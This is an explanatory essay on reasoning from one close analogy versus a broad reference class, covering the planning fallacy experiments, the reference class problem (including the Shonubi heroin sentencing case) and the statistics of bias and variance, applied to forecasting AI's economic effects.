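# Single Close Analogies and Broad Reference Classes in Reasoning about AI

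## Reasoning from one past case or from many

People who forecast how artificial intelligence will develop have little settled theory to work from, so they rely on history. Some pick one past case that seems deeply similar to AI, such as the spread of electric power or the evolution of human intelligence, and study it closely. Others collect many cases that resemble AI only loosely, such as all earlier technologies, and count how often each outcome occurred. Both methods are much older than the debate about AI, and they are usually introduced with a story about a school textbook.

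In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum in judgment and decision making. After about a year, when the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a complete draft would take. The guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, to recall other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch and had reached the same stage. Fox answered that about 40 percent of those teams never finished. Of those that did, he could recall none that took less than seven years or more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average by comparison.

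The team talked for a few minutes, carried on as before, and finished about eight years later. Kahneman and the strategy researcher Dan Lovallo told the story in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Kahneman told it again in *Beware the 'inside view'* (2011), adding that the ministry had lost its enthusiasm by the time the team finished and never used the book. He also added that Fox's own written guess had been as optimistic as everyone else's. Fox knew the history of the other teams but had not connected it with his forecast for this one.

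The story is weak evidence. Fox surveyed the teams from memory, on the spot, and the number he considered is unknown. Kahneman himself called the accuracy of the resulting forecast "surely a fluke". He defended the weaker, more general claim that a well-chosen set of similar cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and can reveal that a forecast made from the plan alone is far off.

### The terms

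The textbook project is the *target*, the case whose outcome the forecaster wants to predict. Each earlier team is a *precedent*, a past case with a known outcome. Together the earlier teams form a *reference class*, a set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable to the target. The 40 percent failure rate is a *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome within a reference class.

The team's written guesses came from the *inside view*, which is prediction from the details and causes of the target itself. The members knew how many chapters they had planned and how long the first two had taken, and they extended that pace with a few months added for safety. Fox's answer about the other teams came from the *outside view*, prediction from the outcomes of a reference class. (People have since stretched both terms to cover other contrasts, as the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* records.)

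Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, explained why the inside view tends to be too optimistic even without wishful thinking. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds, and many other things go right. Each mishap is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time dismisses them all. But if there are ten possible mishaps, independent of each other and each with a 10 percent chance, the chance of escaping all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so a delay is more likely than not. The outside view avoids this problem because the completion times of past projects already include the effects of whatever went wrong, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess which mishap will occur.

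The outside view still uses the details of a case, but to adjust from an average. Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height when one knows only that she lives in New York City. The best guess is the average for women in the city. If one then learns that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, one raises the guess from that average. Kahneman and Tversky built this idea into a five-step procedure for correcting expert forecasts.

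A *single close analogy*, meaning a prediction that rests on one precedent studied in detail, doesn't fit neatly into either the outside view or the inside view. Suppose Fox had described in detail only the earlier team most like Kahneman's. As in the outside view, this would have brought in a fact from outside the project, how long a real team took, which might well have made the group doubt its estimate of 18 to 30 months. But if that team finished in eight years, the group wouldn't have learned from this one outcome that 40 percent of teams gave up, or how much completion times varied. To apply the eight years to the new project, the forecaster also has to argue that whatever slowed the first team is present in the second, which means reasoning about details and causes, as in the inside view. As with the inside view, a hopeful planner can always find a reason why the other team's trouble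 was peculiar to that team.

Research on business decisions makes a similar distinction. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, compared decision makers' use of a few familiar analogies with the use of a whole reference class of them, and used the term "outside view" only for the reference class.

### The planning fallacy experiments

Kahneman and Tversky coined the term *planning fallacy* for the habit of underestimating how long one's own project will take despite knowing that similar projects ran late. At the time, they had anecdotes, one study of engineers repairing power stations, and a procedure that nobody had evaluated systematically. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) later reported what became the standard evidence, five studies with university students.

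The first study involved 37 psychology students near the end of an honours thesis. Asked for their most accurate estimate, the students expected to submit in 33.9 days on average. They took 55.5 days, excluding four who had still not submitted two semesters later. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Students who predicted a longer wait did tend to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, but the estimates had a *bias*, a systematic error in one direction.

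In the second study, Buehler and colleagues warned half of the students that they would check the predictions against the results. The warning made no difference, which suggests that the students were not predicting early finishes just to look diligent. School tasks took 10.7 days against a predicted 5.8, and chores and errands such as fixing a bicycle took 9.2 days against a predicted 5.0.

To look for the cause, the third study had students speak their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. Of those thoughts, 71 percent concerned plans for doing the work, 3 percent concerned things that might go wrong, and 7 percent concerned past experience, mostly past success. When the students later explained an occasion on which they had been late, they blamed more temporary and more specific causes than they did for a friend's lateness, which is one way people can know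 their own record and still not use it.

The fourth study bears most directly on the outside view, and its result is more mixed than usually reported. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer logged when each student finished. Students in one group only predicted when they would finish. Those in a second group first recalled how they had done on similar assignments. Those in a third group recalled their record, worked out when they would finish if they kept to it, and wrote a plausible story of how that could happen.

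| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recalled them and linked them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |

Recalling the past had almost no effect by itself. Linking it to the present task removed the overall optimism, but the typical error stayed the same size because some students were now too pessimistic by about as much as others were too optimistic. Buehler and colleagues wrote that they had no compelling evidence that people can use memories of their own past performance to make more accurate time estimates. They also could not rule out that the third group's gain came from imagining a slower course of events, whatever led them to imagine it.

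The same students remembered finishing such assignments an average of 1.3 days before the deadline, so a strict outside view would have predicted that the two-week group would take about 12.7 days. That group actually took 9.1 days, and its own forecasts averaged 7.9. The outside view's error would have been three times as large as that of the students' forecasts. Buehler and colleagues did not know whether the students' memories were wrong or the hour-long computer task was not much like the assignments they had in mind.

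In the fifth study, other students predicted when the people in the first group would finish. These observers were far more likely to mention the person's past record. They predicted 8.5 days on average, but the actual figure was 6.8. Their errors were no smaller than those of the people doing the work.

Later experiments gave the outside view more support. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, describes two of them in its entry on the subject. In one, Japanese students expected to finish an essay 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it. They said they usually finished 1 day before, so a forecast based on their past record would have been exactly right. In the other, people who pictured in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were just asked for a date said four days before.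 Both groups finished three days before, so picturing the plan in detail made the forecast worse in this case. Buehler, in an overview for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), wrote that dozens of studies had by then supported the explanation in terms of inside and outside views, and that the underestimation appears in both household chores and subway construction.

So the bias is well established, at least for the sort of prediction that these experiments tested. People were forecasting their own essays, errands and theses. They had done many such things before, under similar deadlines, and the same distractions were likely to slow them down again. These conditions are close to ideal for using a reference class. But Kahneman and Tversky described many prediction problems as "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record to consult, such as forecasting the demand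 for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukemia. In such cases, they wrote, the expert has to rely on the particulars. Forecasts about AI often resemble these problems more than the familiar tasks in the experiments.

### Scoring a forecast

Comparing methods of forecasting requires a measure of how good a forecast was. For forecasts in the form of probabilities the common one is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, with 1 standing for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every figure.)

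Students in the second planning study were on average 74 percent sure of finishing their school project by the predicted time, and 37 percent of them did. If we simplify by assuming that every student said exactly 74 percent, the squared error is (1 − 0.74)², or about 0.07, for each student who finished on time and (0 − 0.74)², or about 0.55, for each who did not. The average across all the students is 0.37, clearly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time.

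An outsider who knows nothing else about these students could still use a base rate. Buehler and colleagues had surveyed a class whose members said they finished 68 percent of their projects later than expected, which leaves 32 percent on time. An outsider who predicts 32 percent for every student scores about 0.24, a large improvement on 0.37 but a very small one on 0.25. The base rate corrects the students' overconfidence, but it gives every student the same number, so picking out the ones who will finish requires information about each student.

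### One question about AI

Will AI bring a clear surge in productivity across the American economy within fifty years of the release of ChatGPT in 2022?

One forecaster reasons from electrification. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, and productivity in American factories surged about forty years later, in the 1920s. A common explanation for the delay is that factory owners at first just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, and that the big gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. The surge from AI should arrive around the 2060s if companies have to reorganise themselves in the same way, and sooner if they don't have to because AI reaches them as software over networks they already have. Either way, this forecaster answers yes, with a probability of perhaps 90 percent.

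Another forecaster uses every technology American businesses have adopted since Edison's day as the reference class. This class includes electric power, but also the zip fastener, the fax machine and the refrigerated railway car. Nearly all of these technologies helped a particular trade but had no visible effect on national productivity. If the forecaster counts 200 technologies and credits four with a productivity surge (the numbers are invented), the base rate is 2 percent, and the forecaster concludes that AI will almost certainly not cause one.

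A third approach, *trend extrapolation*, sets aside other technologies and projects forward from past measurements of AI itself, such as its test scores or its use by businesses. It needs no precedent, but anyone who predicts productivity from test scores still has to justify that inference.

If the surge comes, the first forecaster will have a Brier score of 0.01 and the second a score of 0.96. If it does not, the first will score 0.81 and the second almost zero. Nobody can score the forecasts until the surge arrives or 2072 comes. Until then, the two forecasters could agree on every fact about electric motors and fax machines and still disagree about which of them AI is like.

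## Why choosing a reference class is a judgment of similarity

The disagreement between the two productivity forecasters is an example of what philosophers call the *reference class problem*. Any case belongs to many classes, and the outcome is more common in some than in others, so the probability depends on which class the forecaster picks.

The English logician John Venn observed in 1866 that every individual thing has an indefinite number of properties and therefore belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Franklin (2011), in *The Objective Bayesian Conceptualisation of Proof and Reference Class Problems*, repeats Venn's example of John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis). The estimate of Smith's chance of reaching 61 depends on which class is chosen, because Englishmen of 50 and people with consumption survive at very different rates.

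Hans Reichenbach, the German philosopher who named the problem, proposed in 1935 that one should use the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. For Smith, that means consumptive Englishmen of about 50, provided someone has followed enough of them. The rule is sensible because a narrower class uses more of what one knows about Smith, but it picks out a single class only when the candidates nest inside one another. Franklin gives the case of Tex, a Texan philosopher, in a world where 90 percent of Texans and 10 percent of philosophers are rich. Neither class contains the other. Statistics on Texan philosophers would help, but if nobody has them, the two known rates reveal very little about the missing one. Suppose there are 10,000 philosophers, of whom 1,000 are rich and 100 are Texans (the numbers are invented). All 100 Texans could be rich, or none of them could, because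 100 people are too few to noticeably change the overall rate for Texas.

It is tempting to blame all this on the idea that a probability is a frequency. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, as most forecasters of AI do, might hope to escape. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the hope is mistaken, and went through the main interpretations of probability to show why:

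- On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens. Someone first has to divide the possibilities into cases, and different divisions give different answers.
- On the logical interpretation, it is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion. "Tex is a Texan" and "Tex is a Texan philosopher" are different evidence, and they support "Tex is rich" to different degrees.
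- On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. One then has to specify which features make another trial a repetition of the same set-up.
- On the subjectivist interpretation, it is a person's degree of belief. If the only requirement is that the beliefs fit together mathematically, no class is needed, but then the theory permits almost any forecast. If beliefs should also follow known frequencies, the question of which frequencies comes straight back.

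Hájek called the versions of probability interpretations that escape the reference class problem "no-theory" theories, because they leave it obscure why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions. He proposed treating conditional probability as the basic notion. The probability that Tex is rich is 0.9 given that he is a Texan and 0.1 given that he is a philosopher, and these do not conflict because they are conditional on different facts. This removes the puzzle about Tex's "real" probability of being rich, but Hájek conceded that it leaves the practical problem of what to believe about Tex if one has to lend him money. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) accepts his result and concludes that choosing an interpretation of probability won't help with individual cases, where one needs to know which objective facts should constrain one's beliefs.

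### How much heroin did Charles Shonubi carry?

On 10 December 1991, customs officers at JFK Airport detained Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen who had flown in from Lagos. He passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. A jury convicted him for that trip only, but the federal sentencing rules tied the prison term to the total amount smuggled, and the trial judge, Jack Weinstein, concluded that Shonubi had made seven earlier trips. Nobody had seized drugs on those trips, so the court had to estimate how much he had carried.

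Weinstein first multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to get 3,419.2 grams. That total raised the sentencing range from 78–97 months to 151–188 months, and he imposed 151. After an appeals court rejected the calculation, the prosecution's expert, David Boyum, used records of 117 other Nigerian heroin swallowers arrested at the same airport in the same period. He had a computer draw seven of their loads at random, add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, Boyum calculated a 99 percent chance that Shonubi had carried at least 2,090.2 grams on the seven earlier trips.

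Shonubi also had a day job as a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge. In 2001, Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson asked why the court should estimate how much heroin he carried from the class of heroin smugglers and not from the class of toll collectors, who presumably carry none. Nobody would seriously propose using the toll collectors, but Colyvan and his colleagues wanted the principle that excludes them. The rule "use the narrowest class" doesn't exclude them, because the toll collectors at one bridge are a narrow class too.

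A more serious dispute arose because all 117 loads came from trips that ended in arrest, while Shonubi's seven earlier trips had not ended in arrest. Michael Finkelstein, the statistics expert for the defence, objected that smugglers may carry more as they gain experience, and that larger loads may make arrest more likely. If so, estimates based on these records would be too high for Shonubi's early trips. Nobody could check whether experience mattered, because the records did not include how many trips each smuggler had made. A member of the court's expert panel poured a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons, considered how someone would swallow them, and concluded that it requires practice. The panel then assumed that Shonubi's first load equalled the smallest of the 117 and that his loads grew to 427.4 grams. This gave a total of 1,930 grams for all eight trips, or 1,479 grams if he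 learned more slowly.

The 117 smugglers carried an average of 432.1 grams, almost exactly what Shonubi carried on his last trip, so a single close precedent and a large reference class gave practically the same estimate. Estimates differed by a factor of about two depending on whether one assumed that a trip that ends in arrest is like a trip that does not.

Weinstein estimated a total of between 1,000 and 3,000 grams and imposed the same 151 months. The appeals court overruled him again. In *United States v. Shonubi*, Chief Judge Newman (1997) granted that the other smugglers' records arguably offered some basis for an estimate, but held that punishing someone for conduct outside the conviction required evidence about that person's own conduct. The ruling was about fairness and did not settle whether the estimate was sound.

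In one exchange in the case that does bear on forecasting, Weinstein pointed out that the 427.4 grams was also an extrapolation, because a chemist had weighed the heroin in four balloons and multiplied the average by 103. Finkelstein replied that the chemist had picked the four balloons at random from the 103. Nobody had picked the 117 smugglers at random from all smuggling trips. Random selection by itself justifies extrapolating from the sample to the rest, so nobody has to argue that the four balloons resemble the other 99.

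### Likeness in what respect?

Forecasters rarely have a random sample. No one drew electric power and the zip fastener at random from a population of technologies that also includes AI. The forecaster therefore needs another reason to expect the target to turn out as the class did, and the obvious reason is that the two are alike in ways that affect the outcome. Kahneman and Lovallo included this condition in their 1993 description of the outside view, in which the cases are "chosen to be similar in relevant respects" to the present one.

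In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar is uninformative until one adds in what respect. Counting shared properties doesn't help. If any way of grouping things counts as a property, then in a world of *n* things every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because each of the other *n* − 2 things can be either in or out of a group that contains the pair. On this count a language model shares as many properties with a zip fastener as with an electric motor. One has to count only the properties that matter, and which ones matter depends on the purpose. Goodman imagined three glasses, two holding a clear liquid and one a red liquid. The clear liquids look most alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with a drop of dye. A thirsty person would therefore group the red liquid with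 the water, because both are safe to drink.

The forecaster who counts 200 technologies is still reasoning by analogy. AI resembles the fax machine in that people invented both and businesses bought them, and the forecaster assumes that this similarity is a good guide to AI's effect on national productivity. The electrification forecaster assumes that the important similarity is being a general source of power or intelligence around which companies have to reorganise. Either assumption could be wrong, even though the first covers 200 precedents and the second covers only one.

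### Checking relevance with data

A class of many cases, unlike a single precedent, provides a way to test whether a given similarity matters. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon based his account of reference classes on this idea around 1970. He called a class *homogeneous* with respect to an outcome if no further feature divides it into parts where the outcome has different frequencies. In symbols, class A is homogeneous for outcome B if P(B | A and C) = P(B | A) for every feature C identifiable without already knowing the outcome. Salmon recommended using the broadest homogeneous class that contains the target.

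Suppose 40 of 100 teams writing school textbooks gave up (the numbers are again invented). If 20 of the 50 teams with a left-handed leader gave up, and so did 20 of the other 50, handedness makes no difference and a forecaster can ignore it. But if 30 of the 50 teams working for a ministry gave up and only 10 of the 50 working for a publisher did, the class is not homogeneous, and someone forecasting for a ministry team should use 60 percent instead of 40.

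Franklin defends much the same test, with correlation as the measure of relevance. House prices correlate with the number of bathrooms but not with the street number, so an estate agent valuing a house should compare it with houses that have the same number of bathrooms, whatever their street numbers. The ideal class consists of the cases that share all of the target's relevant features. For Shonubi, Franklin chooses Nigerian drug smugglers at JFK in that period, leaving out Shonubi's job as a toll collector because no available data connected toll collecting with the amount of drugs carried. Colyvan and Regan had written in 2007 that there is no principled way to establish which class is relevant. Franklin found that hard to believe, since people and animals constantly judge risks from frequencies and would not survive if they could not tell relevant classes from irrelevant ones.

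This answers the toll-collector puzzle well, and it weakens Goodman's argument somewhat, because data can sometimes show which respects matter. It answers Finkelstein's objection much less well. Experience was plausibly relevant to the size of a load, but the records left it out, so no one could use them to check for a correlation.

Dividing a class by more features can also leave too few cases in each group. Ten yes-or-no features produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible groups, and 117 smugglers cannot fill them. Franklin admits that when the ideal class is too small, one has to use several broader classes and weigh their results against each other, which he calls a difficult problem. The legal scholar Edward Cheng has proposed treating it as a problem of model selection, in which a statistician balances fit to the data against complexity. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025)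 points out that even with plenty of cases, no finite amount of data can verify that a class is homogeneous, because homogeneity is a claim about every possible way of dividing it. The paper also argues that the problem becomes more manageable for someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once, such as a lender or an insurer. Statistical tools can then reduce the problem efficiently, but they still cannot solve it for one individual.

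Choosing a reference class for AI is most awkward when AI has a feature that no precedent had. Suppose that AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI systems. No earlier technology did this, so past cases can't show whether the feature correlates with anything else. A forecaster who leaves it out because the data don't show that it matters has misread the data, which contain no evidence either way. Deciding whether it matters requires thinking about how the technology works.

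Choosing a class need not be arbitrary. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007), a reply to two legal scholars who had used the problem against mathematical treatments of evidence, concedes that reference class problems are everywhere. But it argues that people who calculate with a class need not believe it can be selected "without an act of judgment". An expert witness can choose a class, give reasons, and let the court assess them. Experts can also report results for several classes. In one Florida murder trial, a DNA expert gave the chance of a coincidental match separately for African-Americans, Caucasians and Hispanics, since the killer could have belonged to any of these groups. A forecaster can likewise report estimates from several classes, and the spread between them shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of class.

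### Reference class tennis

People who argue about AI on internet forums ran into the same problem in the 2000s. They had learned from research on planning that the outside view beats the inside view, and some of them began using this to answer any argument from the details of a new case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, criticized the habit in a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). In it, Plato argues that since waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, the living must come from the dead, and so our souls exist in Hades. His opponent, Phaecrinon, objects that death and sleep are different. Plato replies that pointing out differences is the inside view, which is what software managers use when they explain why their own project won't be late.

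Phaecrinon then offers a class of his own, suggesting that life could be like a candle, which burns down and does not light again the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with cyclical processes such as sleep, but Phaecrinon doesn't. He adds that nobody drew these "cyclical processes" at random from a great barrel, which is Finkelstein's point about the 117 smugglers. If two people each take the outside view with a different class, they have nothing further to say to each other, whereas evidence could settle an argument about what happens inside a dying body.

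Forum users came to call this *reference class tennis*, because each side answers the other's reference class with one that suits its own case. Yudkowsky titled a 2010 post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, after people's habit of using the phrase to end arguments. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a LessWrong post friendlier to the method, starts from the rule that mainstream scientists are usually right and contrarians usually wrong, but acknowledges that people can dispute the proper class. Climate scientists look very credible as members of "mainstream science", but a sceptic could try to group them with people who have predicted disasters. With AI, one side can choose "new technologies", most of which did little harm, and the other can choose "more intelligent species arriving among less intelligent ones".

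Yudkowsky thought the outside view has a limited domain. It works when many people have attempted the same kind of task, with the same kind of delay, and tend to be too optimistic about it. Detailed internal reasoning works when engineers understand the parts precisely, which is how they could land a spacecraft on the Moon before any had landed there. Phaecrinon says that perhaps neither method gives a good answer for a process that is both new and poorly understood.

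Plato, who speaks last, replies that an outside view may be a poor estimate and still be the best one available. Someone who has watched many people sleep, and no animals, has little basis for guessing how long a cat will sleep, but eight hours is a more sensible guess than an invented number. He adds that if the details of a new process are hard to reason about, two conflicting outside views might each be more reliable than the best inside view.

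The Shonubi case partly supports this reply. Statisticians who reanalysed the data after the trial found that the inference to a total above 3,000 grams was unstable, because it depended on a few unusually large loads. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the total was above 1,000 grams even on the reading most favourable to Shonubi. The imperfect reference class still gave strong reason not to be confident that he had carried almost nothing on the earlier trips.

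Reference classes are more helpful when the plausible ones agree. If they all put the probability of an event between 1 and 5 percent, someone who is 90 percent sure it will happen needs a very good argument. In the productivity example, the classes gave 2 percent and 90 percent, which together rule out very little. A poor class can also make a forecaster overconfident. A forecast of 2 percent is very confident, and its only support here is the judgment that AI belongs with the other technologies in the class.

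### Should people stop saying "outside view"?

By 2021, people were using the term "outside view" for much more than reference classes. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposed that people stop using it. He had earlier summarized the research on superforecasters and recommended using the outside view much more. He had since noticed people, himself included, applying the term to many different things, which he listed from memory of hundreds of conversations.

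| Practice that people call the outside view | What the forecaster does |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Counts how often the outcome occurred in similar cases |
| Trend extrapolation | Extends a past series, such as the growth of the world economy |
| "Foxy" aggregation | Uses several methods and averages them with intuitive weights |
| Bias correction | Moves an estimate to offset a suspected bias |
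| Deference to the many | Adopts the view of expert surveys, markets or conventional opinion |
| Anti-weirdness heuristic | Distrusts a claim because it sounds like science fiction |
| Priors | Starts from a sense that such events are rare, with or without a count |

His list for "inside view" was just as mixed. It included having a causal model, having any model at all, trusting a few chosen people, imagining the future in detail, and drawing on expertise in the subject. It also included trend extrapolation when it came with an argument for using that particular trend. A well-known forecast of AI timelines by the researcher Ajeya Cotra was on both lists.

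Kokotajlo thought most of these practices had their uses, but he objected that the evidence for one of them makes the rest seem better supported than they are. The planning experiments support correcting a forecast with the record of similar cases. They don't support lengthening an estimate of AI timelines by an intuitive amount because AI enthusiasts are probably biased, or dismissing a scenario because it sounds strange. Yet people describe all of these as "taking the outside view". He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses of the phrase involved a reference class. That figure is an impression, but anyone can check his complaint by asking people who use the phrase what they counted.

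After a correction from Yudkowsky, he also distinguished reference classes from analogies. He described an analogy as like a reference class "with lower standards", because the sample can be small and the similarity weaker. A proper reference class needs many cases that closely resemble the one being forecast. By that standard, neither forecaster of the productivity question has one, because electrification is a single case and the 200 technologies have little in common with AI beyond being technologies.

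A LessWrong reviewer agreed with much of this but thought the remedy went too far. The reviewer wrote that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", but nobody concludes that we should give up those words. The point of tabooing a word is to recall what you meant by it, and then you can use it again. The reviewer had found the distinction between inside and outside views very helpful in practice, and remembered the slogan "taboo the outside view" as mostly bad for conversations. A milder rule would be to pause before using the term and to ask other people which practice they mean. Kokotajlo called this version sensible but stood by his own. Others had told him that the slogan helped, and he suggested polling the community to find out.

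Kokotajlo and the reviewer disagree about whether the items on each list have anything important in common. Kokotajlo thought one could shuffle the two lists and produce other distinctions at least as principled. Another reviewer liked the post but kept using both terms. This reviewer uses "outside" for reasoning about patterns and "inside" for reasoning about mechanisms, and thinks that knowing which kind an argument belongs to helps in seeing its purpose, without implying that either kind is better. The same reviewer shared Kokotajlo's worry about borrowed prestige, and thought people overstated the strength of the reasoning behind economist Robin Hanson's comparison of AI with the arrival of farming and of industry when they called it an "outside view".

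## The statistics of few close cases and many distant ones

The electrification forecaster trusts one precedent because it seems close to AI, while the other forecaster trusts 200 because there are so many of them. A single case may have turned out as it did partly by luck, so a forecast based on it can be far off even if the case is like the target. Averaging many cases reduces this error, called *variance*. But if those cases all differ from the target in some way that matters, the average also has a systematic error, called *bias*, which stays about the same however many cases one adds.

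Suppose a forecaster predicts a number, such as how many months a project will take, by averaging *n* precedents. Let *b* be the bias, the gap between the average for cases of this kind and the value one should expect for the target. Let σ be the standard deviation of the cases, roughly how far a typical one lies from their average. Let ρ be the correlation between any two cases, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Then:

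expected squared error = b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The formula follows from writing the forecast's error as *b* plus the average of the *n* individual deviations. The deviations are zero on average, so the expected squared error is b² plus the variance of their average. Squaring that average multiplies every deviation by every deviation, including itself, and divides the total by n². The *n* products of a deviation with itself contribute σ² each on average, and the other n(n − 1) contribute ρσ² each. The variance is therefore [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n², which simplifies to the second term of the formula. The target will also deviate by chance, but that adds the same amount to every method's expected squared error, so the formula leaves it out.

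Here is the formula at work with invented numbers, taking σ as 20 throughout.

| Precedents | b | ρ | b² | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 close case | 5 | – | 25 | 400 | 425 |
| 25 distant cases, independent | 15 | 0 | 225 | 16 | 241 |
| 25 distant cases, correlated | 15 | 0.3 | 225 | 131 | 356 |
| 25 very distant cases, independent | 25 | 0 | 625 | 16 | 641 |

The 25 distant cases have three times the bias of the close one, but their average is still more accurate because averaging cuts the variance from 400 to 16. A correlation of 0.3 between the distant cases removes more than half of that advantage, making them about as informative as three independent cases. However many cases are added, the variance can't fall below 0.3 × 400, or 120. If the bias of the distant cases reaches 25, the single close case is more accurate.

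The result also depends on σ. If cases of this kind hardly vary, one is enough. Someone who has watched one kettle boil, for example, can forecast the next one well. With σ at 5 instead of 20, the close case would have an expected squared error of 50 and the 25 distant ones about 226. The argument for averaging is strongest where outcomes depend heavily on luck, as they do for textbooks and probably for technologies.

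Correlation arises when the same circumstances affected many of the precedents. If 25 technologies all spread during one long economic boom, they may all have spread faster than they otherwise would have, and a forecast for a technology that arrives in a slump will be too fast. (If the new technology arrives in the same boom, the shared influence isn't an error, and the formula is too pessimistic.)

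### What the cases can and cannot reveal

A single case gives no estimate of σ. The usual estimate is based on the sum of squared deviations from the average divided by n − 1, which for one case is zero divided by zero. Factories took about forty years to benefit from electric power, but nobody can tell from that one delay whether it was typical or whether slightly different circumstances would have made it 15 years or 80. The forecaster can borrow a figure for σ from elsewhere, as forecasters of technology costs do when they pool the records of many technologies, but the forecast then uses a reference class as well as an analogy. With 25 independent cases, the estimate of σ is typically off by about 15 percent.

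Estimating *b* is harder. Suppose the 25 precedents are textbook teams with between 5 and 15 members, and the larger teams took longer. A forecaster with a team of 12 can fit that trend and remove much of the bias. A forecaster with a team of 300 has to assume that the trend continues to twenty times the largest size on record. The data fit both a delay that levels off at 20 members and one that keeps growing. Leaving out each past team in turn and predicting it from the rest doesn't help, because all of those teams are inside the range. People who argue about whether AI is too unlike earlier technologies for their record to apply are arguing about *b*, and adding more earlier technologies won't settle the argument.

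### Choosing how many neighbours to use

A forecaster can also use some of the cases, rather than one or all of them. The *nearest-neighbour* method ranks the precedents by similarity to the target and averages the closest *n*. As *n* grows, the variance falls but the bias tends to rise, because each added case is less similar to the target. The next table is for independent cases, with σ still at 20 and a hypothetical bias that grows as shown.

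| Closest cases averaged | Bias | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 425 |
| 4 | 6 | 136 |
| 10 | 9 | 121 |
| 25 | 15 | 241 |
| 100 | 25 | 629 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few added cases. Going from one case to four removes two thirds of the error and adds almost no bias, so even someone who strongly prefers close precedents should want a second, third and fourth.

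In practice nobody knows the biases in the middle column. With a long enough record, a forecaster can choose *n* by *cross-validation*, which means hiding each past case in turn, predicting it from its *n* closest neighbours, and choosing the *n* with the smallest overall error. Franklin (2010) describes this in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* as the usual way to decide how much to smooth data.

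Meteorologists have long used this method, which they call *analogue forecasting*. They search the records for past weather that looked like today's and predict that what followed then will follow now. In 1969 Edward Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily records for pairs of similar atmospheric states. He described each state by the heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 points over the Northern Hemisphere, and found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

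Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, recount Huug van den Dool's 1994 explanation of why forecasters fail to find close matches. Let α be the probability that a random past case matches the target on one feature, and suppose that *D* independent features matter. A random past case then matches on all of them with probability αᴰ, so a forecaster needs about 3/αᴰ past cases for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such match. If one case in ten matches on any given feature, the forecaster needs about 300 cases for two features, 300,000 for five, and 30 billion for ten. Van den Dool calculated that it would take about 10³⁰ years to find two atmospheric flow patterns that match over the whole Northern Hemisphere to within the error of the instruments.

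The same arithmetic applies to the forecaster with 200 technologies. If half of all technologies match AI on any given yes-or-no feature, the forecaster can expect at least one of the 200 to match AI on all of about six independent features. If only one in ten matches on each feature, 200 technologies are too few to expect a match on even two. So if someone lists a dozen important respects in which AI resembles electric power, either the resemblance is a remarkable coincidence or the features tend to occur together.

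That second possibility matters because features that vary together count as fewer features. Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012) showed this in *The prediction of future from the past*, using a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere. They ran it with 20 variables and with 21, choosing settings at which the 21-variable version had only about 3 effective degrees of freedom, against 6.6 for the 20-variable version. Both versions were chaotic, meaning that small differences between two states grow quickly. In the 21-variable version, they could find past states within a ten-thousandth of the system's full range of the current one. In the 20-variable version, they found none closer than about a hundredth, even with ten million past states to search. How hard it was to find a good match depended on how many ways the system could effectively vary, and the number of variables was a poor guide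 to that.

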